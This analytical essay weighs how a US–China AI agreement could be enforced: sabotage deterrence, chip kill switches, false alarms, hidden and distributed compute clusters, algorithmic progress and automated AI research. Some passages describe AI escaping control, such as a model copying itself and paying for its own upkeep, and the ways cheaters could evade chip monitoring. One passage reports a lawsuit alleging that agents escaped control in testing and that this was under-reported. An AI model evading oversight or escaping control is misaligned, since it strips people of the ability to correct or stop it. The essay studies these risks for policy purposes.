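In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that rival powers might restrain each other even without a treaty. If one great power tried to build AI capable of overpowering another, they expected the other to sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. Knowing this, countries would hesitate to bid for dominance. They called this Mutual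 Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea by arguing that AI projects are vulnerable. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They want countries to keep these weak points, tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage, and add inspections over time. They would start by deterring fully autonomous AI research, in which huge numbers of AIs design the next generation without people.

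Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a country that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. The calculation above supports this objection. If being caught only returned a country to the 60 it had under the agreement, cheating would be worth 90 − 30d, which is more than 60 unless detection is certain. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether sabotage could hold back progress at all.

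Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow a race. A country would have to spend heavily to protect its project, and after each attack it would have reason to fear a worse one. If it continued anyway, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions. This is plausible, but it means sabotage deters mainly through the threat of something worse, which between the United States and China could be war.

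### Plan A's threat to destroy compute

Plan A builds a similar threat into the agreement. Each country's new chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending them a code. As a second safeguard, new American data centres would be in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, within easy reach of the rival. If foreign troops came to seize a data centre, its staff would wreck the chips before leaving. Scher and colleagues mention similar kill switches as an optional way to discourage countries from leaving their proposed treaty.

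The data centres' locations are meant to make a fight unlikely. According to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, if the data centres were further from the rival, their owner might be able to defend them, or the rival might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. Each country would also have a "cold storage" stock of chips that would survive a breakdown of the deal, in roughly the proportions that existed before it.

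Without such a threat, the plan could make a later race much more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

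### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Forethought worries most that the victim of a violation wouldn't respond. Fear of retaliation deters attacks in a nuclear standoff, but under Plan A it could protect the country that broke the deal. If the United States began a forbidden project, China could destroy the American data centres only by giving up its own. To prevent a quick rebuild, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which make up most of the physical economy in the scenario.

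China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, but the chips in cold storage are split 80% to 8%. Carrying out the threat would therefore take China from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that destroying compute is meant to hurt the economies of the countries that do it, because they should do it only to prevent something even worse. For lesser disputes they could use tariffs, other trade controls or public protest. But he accepts that a country might break the agreement because it doubts that others would carry out the threat. In his example, a new American president believes that researchers have made superintelligence safe and tells companies to go ahead. Other countries have doubts, but not enough to wreck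 their own economies, so they don't act and hope that the president is right.

Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than the present race, because people would have had years to study the danger and other countries would have stepped in if they had expected to be conquered. That is a fair defence of the deal, but it also means the threat of intervention would deter only violations other countries found terrifying, and a government that wanted to cheat would try to look reassuring.

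Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI to bomb data centres when it detects a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat much more believable. But it would conflict with the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, that humans should be involved in military decisions. It would also mean that no human would check for a false alarm before the bombing.

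Another option is to make the agreement depend less on the threat. Forethought leans towards banning new data centres at first and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms, so that countries would have less compute to race with if the agreement broke down. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but points out that countries can't undo the invention of an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre.

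The threat is also harder to arrange with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy part of Europe's compute, so Europe and China could break the deal together.

### Could a country use the threat for something else?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that the two economies may not depend equally on AI. Suppose losing the data centres would cut American output by 50% and Chinese output by 20%. China could then sign the deal, trigger the destruction of the data centres and gain relative to the United States. It could also threaten to do so in a dispute over Taiwan, and Washington would have to take the threat seriously. The critique adds that Beijing might fear an unstable American president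 having the same power.

Kokotajlo argues that destroying compute would be too damaging for anybody to do it over a tariff. This deterrent works well if both sides would suffer about equally, but not in the example above. The cold storage stocks help somewhat because, although China would lose less output than America, it would be left with only a tenth of America's compute. China would therefore be tempted to destroy compute only if its advantage in ordinary industry mattered more than being so far behind in AI, which would become less likely as AI improved.

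The two governments could also keep their dependence on each other more equal by limiting how much of each economy ran on chips that the other could switch off. That would make the deal safer to sign, but it would leave more compute for a race if the deal collapsed.

### When has a country crossed the line?

Nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal, because radar can detect missiles in flight and each side knows the other has it. The critic argues that the equivalent for AI would be a panel of experts who often disagree. Wildeford makes a similar objection to MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, arguing that countries have no agreed red lines, can see little of each other's progress and may not know who sabotaged a project.

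Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur. Countries would attack a project to stop it rather than to avenge an earlier attack, and the risk of sabotage can deter a country from pursuing a project no matter who the saboteur would be. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter countries. American generals have said that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

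That comparison makes MAIM look somewhat better than it is. Everybody would notice if the American power grid failed, but a company can hand its research over to AI gradually and in private. AI is already speeding up its own development, so a ban on fully autonomous research would require governments to say how much human involvement is enough. They could instead limit something simpler to measure, such as the share of a company's compute that it uses for research, but companies could make dangerous progress while staying below the limit.

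Deterrence also depends on rivals having time to react. David Abecassis of MIRI warns that AI might go from autonomous research to superintelligence within days or weeks, which would be too fast. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months to years. Both could be right at different times, since the process would speed up as compute grew.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals would struggle to see enough of each other's progress for MAIM to be stable. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say this would be true in any race. They are right, but that doesn't make MAIM work. Inspections would help more. Under Plan A, companies would publish their research logs in real time, so a rival could see forbidden work at a declared data centre almost at once. MAIM therefore looks more useful as the threat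 behind a monitored agreement than as a substitute for one.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

A country that attacked a data centre might intend to destroy only chips, but the other side couldn't be sure. Many of America's data centres are in northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and Kokotajlo thinks Chinese missile strikes there could easily lead to a world war. The same attack in Mongolia would kill fewer people and look less like the start of an invasion. He hopes being able to strike there would help governments avoid a wider war, though he still calls the situation very scary.

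Countries that are behind in AI may see even less reason to wait before attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Rehman and colleagues worry that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the AI race, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them.

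That may be true of the early steps. If China slowed an American training run with a cyberattack, the United States could investigate before responding. But a country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage within weeks would have good reason to skip the early steps. Its rival might well anticipate this and strike first.

### Who decides, and what happens after a false alarm?

No proposal includes a judge that both countries would have to obey. Under MAIM, each government relies on its own spies and decides for itself. Under Plan A, everyone can read the published research, but each country still decides for itself whether to act.

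Under the MIRI treaty, a council would rule on violations, but in practice the United States and China would judge each other. Each runs its own verification and receives everything that the treaty's technical body learns. Either could also attack as a protective action without the council's permission. The council would review the attack afterwards, but either country could block a ruling against itself.

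A government that suspected its rival of cheating would sometimes be wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival is cheating in a given year, and that monitoring raises an alarm in 90% of the years when it cheats and 5% of the years when it doesn't. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is really cheating is only about 49%. That would justify an urgent inspection but hardly an airstrike.

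False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a country that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If a compliant country had a one-in-four chance of being punished, compliance would be worth 50 instead of 60, and the chance of catching a real cheat would have to rise from 43% to 57% to deter cheating.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would have involved far more missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right, and sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the alarm. An AI agreement would need people with the time and authority to judge whether a reported violation is real, and reversible measures they could take in the meantime.

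The obvious response to a suspected violation is to switch off the data centre. Its owner could do so voluntarily while inspectors looked for a fault, or the rival could withhold the codes for that one site. At the earlier estimate of $680 million a year for 100,000 H100s, a week's shutdown would waste about $13 million of chip time. An agreement could promise compensation for false alarms, which would make an honest owner more willing to cooperate. The two governments could use their new incident channel to give the first warning, once they agreed what counts as an incident.

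This works only for data centres that both sides know about. If one country suspected the other of hiding a site, the accused country might have nothing to shut down and no quick way to prove that the site didn't exist. Inspectors would have to visit, and even an honest government might refuse if the place was a missile base. The two countries could agree in advance on limited checks for sensitive places, such as measuring power and cooling from outside the fence.

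Forethought calculates that an intelligence explosion in 2033 would take two weeks. That could be just long enough for the MIRI treaty's deadlines for answering a complaint and admitting inspectors. By 2040, an explosion could be over within the 36 hours that the treaty gives an accused country to acknowledge the complaint.

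## Would enforcement get easier or harder as AI advances?

AI progress will probably make enforcement harder over the next few years. The compute needed to train a dangerous model is falling fast, some of the changes under way can't be undone, and most of the tools that would help inspectors aren't ready.

### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 3-fold, the training compute needed for a given capability falls to a third after a year, halving every seven or eight months. At 60-fold, it halves every two months.

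The lower figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The higher comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which used models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, MIRI took the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. A weighted average of the lines gave 60 times a year, but the median line gave 16. MIRI's forecast for the next year was about 20, with an 80% chance of falling between 2 and 200.

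Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The range is wide partly because each trend line is fitted to only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a 244-million-fold saving per year. Companies also train models to do well on the tests researchers use to compare them, which makes progress look faster than it is.

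Even a correct average might not apply to a hidden project. MIRI measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what another model can already do. A project that cheated on Plan A could catch up this way, because companies operating legally would be ahead of it and publishing their methods. During a halt, a hidden project would have nobody to copy, so it would probably progress more slowly.

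Much of the progress in efficiency may also come from better data. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs don't look that different. One explanation is that companies now spend billions of dollars on carefully prepared training data. A hidden project might miss some of these gains, because a huge private collection of training tasks is harder to pass on than an algorithm described in a published paper.

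Other gains appear only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but that is far beyond the scale of the experiments, which were small. If this is right, some of what looks like steady invention comes from using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs. A hidden cluster that couldn't grow would get only the gains from new ideas and data.

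### When could a hidden cluster train a dangerous model?

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, about twice the largest training run known in 2025. If each hidden H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, ten thousand of them would do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. They would need almost eight years to train a model with that capability using today's methods.

If the requirement falls to a third each year, it will fall by a factor of eight in about 1.9 years, and the cluster could then train the model in a year. The table shows how long it would take, at different rates of progress, before a cluster could train a model with this capability in a year.

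| Hidden H100s | 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.1 years | 1.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 1,000 | 10.8 years | 4.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 1 | 28 years | 10 years | 4.9 years | 2.8 years |

If the minimum size of a dangerous hidden site shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, it shrinks tenfold about every two years. Satellites can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s but could easily miss one with 1,000, so inspectors might have about two years between needing to find sites of the first size and needing to find sites of the second. If the minimum shrinks by a factor of 60 each year, they would have less than seven months.

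Some of the assumptions favour the cheating project: it gets every new method immediately, none of its chips fail, and it uses all its chips for a single training run, leaving none for experiments. The finished model could also arrive up to a year later than the table shows, because the training run itself takes a year.

The assumed chip speed is conservative, though. If each H100 ran at the 10¹⁵ operations a second used earlier, which is half its maximum rate, 10,000 chips would reach the capability in about one year instead of 1.9. A larger hidden project wouldn't have to wait for better methods. In one branch of Plan A's scenario, China hides 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could do 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months.

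The starting point of 10²⁷ FLOP is a guess. If the true figure were ten times higher, each duration in the 3-times column would be about two years longer.

### How much time would limits on research buy?

The 1.5-times column shows what might happen if an agreement restricted research as well as chips. At that rate, the compute requirement halves about 0.6 times a year, compared with 1.6 times at the 3-times rate and 5.9 times at the 60-times rate. To reach the 1.5-times rate, research limits would have to slow progress by nearly two-thirds from the 3-times rate or by nine-tenths from the 60-times rate.

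Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That cut would be enough in both cases if progress slowed in proportion. A cap on training runs would help too. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Researchers limited to small clusters might therefore make fewer such advances, but they could still make the many smaller improvements that need only a few chips.

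Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Researchers might move to countries that don't cooperate. Governments that keep inspectors out of military data centres might also keep them out of secret research programmes, so even a country with no such programme could struggle to prove that it has none.

### Could a cheat use many small sites?

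Distributed training spreads one training run over many sites connected by ordinary networks. It threatens a chip agreement because each site can be small enough to escape monitoring. Under the MIRI treaty, owners could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents in an unmonitored cluster. A cheater could assemble the equivalent of 10,000 H100s from 625 such clusters, each legal on its own.

Google and smaller groups continue to publish ways to train models with less communication between sites. Barnett suggests several countermeasures, including a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to fit a large model on them. Governments could also lower the permitted size of these clusters, but inspectors would then have to track many more owners. Internet companies could look for unusual traffic between sites, though a skilled violator might disguise it.

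A government would also need people to run all those sites, so a whistleblower might be more likely to expose 625 clusters than one data centre. The method is probably most useful to a state that can place its clusters in universities and government offices, where a few chips attract no attention.

### Which changes can't be undone?

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how reversible each one is.

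| Barnett's judgement | Changes |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and gains from longer inference; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing its weights; releasing AI that can operate without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
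| Reversible | Methods that fool chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence |

The first group consists of knowledge and files. Once someone discovers a training method that needs less compute, it remains available, so any later agreement would have to cover smaller clusters from the start. The same is true of methods that gain more capability from longer inference.

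A developer that wants to delete a model's weights may find it hard to remove every copy. Companies train a frontier model with many copies of the weights on different chips, and save more copies as training goes on. Even tamper-proof logs might not account for every copy, because someone could recover the weights by measuring a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief. Barnett therefore thinks that training a catastrophically dangerous model should at least lead to monitoring of the developer's inference, although a copy of the weights might already be elsewhere.

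Police might stop a model's weights from spreading if the developer has shared them with only a few people, but nobody can once thousands of people have downloaded them. An AI that could copy itself to new computers and pay for its own upkeep would be even harder to stop. A RAND report that Barnett cites considered disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet. Even those measures might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

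The reversible changes are mostly political, and a new government could undo several of them. But Barnett may be too optimistic about company influence. The same paper warns that AI companies could use persuasive AI to win public support for continued development, and cites a company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. If AI becomes much better at persuasion, voters might find this influence hard to undo.

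The changes also make one another worse. Hidden chips become more dangerous as methods improve. A model that can do AI research would speed up that improvement and make research limits harder to enforce.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop a dangerous successor. By late 2026, the strongest models were at least close to meeting this definition.

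On 5 November the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic had made two years' progress in one year, judged by its models' test scores, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR attached substantial uncertainty to the estimate. Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from the public because it might help competitors. Foreign governments would lack that evidence too, so they couldn't easily tell how far American automation had gone.

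In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three new models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High", making it the first released model with that rating, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026).

AI agents now write code, repair research systems and run experiments, according to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published on 30 November. In some projects, they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, but their share of the decisions is shrinking. Anthropic says people made less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of its research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

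AI agents seem to be weakest at coming up with original ideas. In August Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents without internet access compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The newest models did far better than the rest, but none found a fundamentally new method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds agents short of creativity and judgement, and warns that a lack of compute or real-world data could hold back progress even after agents improve.

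A hidden project may not need much creativity, because it could copy ideas from published papers and use AI for the engineering, which AI already does well. It could then employ fewer people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers, and inspectors would learn less from interviewing the world's leading researchers. AI can therefore weaken enforcement well before it can run a laboratory by itself.

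### Could a small project set off an intelligence explosion?

The greater danger is that AI research done by AI systems becomes self-sustaining, with each improvement making the next one come sooner. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether this could happen with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which is roughly the position a hidden project would be in.

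In the model, AI must become able to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks left for people will limit overall progress. At the same time, it must need less compute for each task, because the same chips will have to cover more and more tasks. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance must increase the supply of research enough to produce the next one, which takes more research.

If each doubling of total research effort also doubled the work AI could do with a given number of chips, progress would continue at a steady rate. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, only slightly above that twofold threshold. Growth in the range of tasks AI can do exceeds its own threshold by a wider margin.

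Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and 49% of the runs produced a self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli doesn't treat 49% as the probability that one will happen, because the data are too poor for a precise forecast. The rate of efficiency gains alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

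In this model, having fewer chips would delay an explosion but wouldn't prevent one. That would be alarming for enforcement, but the model leaves out the compute that researchers need to run experiments and train new AI systems, which is what a small hidden cluster would lack most.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* expects both shortages to slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent it, since better methods also make experiments and training more efficient. If so, the first AI that could fully automate AI research might produce far better AI within months on the same hardware. Epoch AI's essay on software progress leans toward compute being a strong bottleneck, but still gives about a 15% chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. Even a 15% chance would give governments reason to treat any hidden cluster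 with a model capable of AI research as an emergency.

### What would make enforcement easier?

AI could help build the inspection tools that an agreement needs. Harack and colleagues estimated that checking what data centres compute would take about five years of serious work. If half of that time went on design and software, and AI doubled the pace of that half, the total would fall to a little under four years. Manufacturing the devices, installing them and guarding them against tampering would be harder to speed up. AI would also help a cheating government look for weaknesses in the finished devices.

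As AI gets cheaper, inspectors can search more records, but cheaters can also use it to write convincing false ones. Inspectors keep an advantage where a record has to match something physical, such as a chip's serial number or a power reading, so cheaper AI will probably help them most in finding diverted chips and least in finding secret research.

Warning signs could increase political will to limit AI. Way Into AI reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed an emergency power to shut AI down and a cap on self-improving AI. These state proposals wouldn't bind the federal government or China, but few American politicians were suggesting anything similar a year earlier. Warnings can also fail to reach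 the public, as the lawsuit alleges most of OpenAI's did.

Monitored compute could also grow much faster than hidden compute. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. That is 200 times the size of a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s. If the world's monitored compute doubled every year and a hidden project that started with 1% of the total couldn't grow, its share would fall to about 0.03% after five years.

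Under Plan A, this growing lead would make it hard for a secret project to overtake the legal ones, but it would do much less about dangers that don't depend on who is ahead. A hidden model that could design a pandemic virus would be just as deadly however capable legal AI became, unless legal AI had been used to build defences. A halt would benefit little from this effect, because monitored compute would stop growing too.

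### When would promises stop binding?

A country with a decisive strategic advantage would not need to fear punishment. It might have weapons that nobody could resist, or a defence that made it safe from nuclear attack. It might also be so productive that a trade embargo didn't matter.

In the earlier deterrence example, a country that cheated got 90 if it wasn't caught and 20 if it was. With a decisive advantage, it would get 90 either way, so even certain detection would no longer deter it.

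Inspectors would therefore have to find a secret project before it reached that point. In the example, a 4% chance of discovery each year was enough to deter a project that needed 14 years. If automated research cut the time needed to two years, the yearly chance would have to be 24%.

The prospect of such an advantage can also stop a deal from being made. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from a race is 20%, so that an open race between equals is worth 44 points to each country. China might fear that the United States would gain a decisive advantage under the agreement and then use it to take everything, leaving China with the loser's 10 points. China would prefer the race if it put the chance of this betrayal above 32%. If China were far behind, with only a 20% chance of winning a race, it would accept a chance of betrayal of up to about 75%, because it would probably lose the race anyway.

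Governments can reduce the problem by delivering rewards early. A vaccine or a power station that China already has will still be useful if the United States later breaks its word, while a promised share of profits in 2040 may be worth nothing. Governments can also try to stop either side from getting a decisive advantage, as Plan A does by keeping the two countries' capabilities close.

### Could AI make a promise binding?

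The two countries might build the agreement into the AI itself. They could jointly train models to refuse to attack either country or exceed the agreed limits, and then let those models run their data centres and weapons factories. A future president who wanted to break the agreement couldn't simply order the models to do so.

This would require far better ways of checking what a model will do than anyone has now. As with a jointly trained AI inspector, each country would suspect the other of tampering with the training data. The owner could also retrain the model or secretly run a second one without the restriction, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden clusters. And a promise that nobody could break would be dangerous if its terms were wrong or the AI misunderstood them.

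Simpler devices could hold a country to an agreement sooner. Plan A's chips would stop working without regular codes from the rival, and using them wouldn't require anyone to trust an AI. But they constrain a country only while it depends on them. A government that had used its AI to build robot armies or a secret chip factory could let its data centres shut down and still win. AI might therefore help make an agreement binding among roughly equal countries, but it offers little protection from a country that already has a decisive advantage.

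### Is it better to sign early or wait for clearer danger?

Waiting has advantages. Governments would know more about the risks, inspection tools would be better, and a serious incident might persuade leaders to accept inspections they would refuse today. Countries would also avoid giving up medicines and economic growth to prevent a danger that might prove small. One of Plan A's authors expects a deal to become more feasible later, because AI will have affected people's lives more.

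But delay weakens the agreement itself. In the hidden-cluster example, if the training requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, a two-year delay would reduce it from 10²⁷ to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a site with 10,000 H100s would be dangerous from the day the agreement began. If the requirement fell by a factor of 60 each year, a site with 1,000 H100s could train the model in about eight days after the same delay.

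Political obstacles could grow as well. Barnett expects people, companies and armies to depend more on AI, and investors to put more money into data centres that pay off only if AI keeps improving. The world might also split into more independent powers, and a US–China agreement would then no longer bring in most other countries. A war between the United States and China would probably end any negotiations and give both a stronger reason to race.

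Governments can't count on recognizing the last safe moment to act before it passes. Barnett argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or how to tell whether it could produce a dangerous successor. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. The public evidence could therefore be months out of date.

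The same Plan A author thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had automated coding at AI companies. The scenario starts the deal about a year before that. Way Into AI reports that Plan A's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will most likely arrive in 2027, largely because of METR's finding about Anthropic. If they are right, the best time to start the deal is about now, but neither government has offered to accept limits.

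Waiting can make an agreement less likely to work, but governments can offset some of that loss by preparing. Suppose the two governments have a 5% chance of signing an agreement this year, and it would have an 80% chance of working. After a frightening incident two years from now, the chance of signing might be 25%, but the agreement might have only a 40% chance of working because more chips were hidden and less compute was needed. The overall chance of success would still be higher, at 10% instead of 4%. If governments spent the two years tracking chips and testing inspection equipment, and this raised the chance of the agreement working to 60%, the overall chance of success would be 15%.

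Barnett recommends steps of this kind, most of which cost little compared with a halt. Governments could find existing chip stockpiles, require new chips to confirm their location in order to work, and make AI companies report dangerous capabilities. They could also encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips, which would leave fewer owners to trace later.

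Some of these steps could conflict. Barnett wants to keep chip manufacturing concentrated by restricting exports of chipmaking machines, but also wants more diplomacy with China. China sees such restrictions as an attempt to hold it back and has responded by building its own supply chain. A less divisive early step, which Scher and colleagues also suggest, would be for the two governments to tell each other where their large data centres are and what their best AI can do. They could begin this in their new AI dialogue without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.
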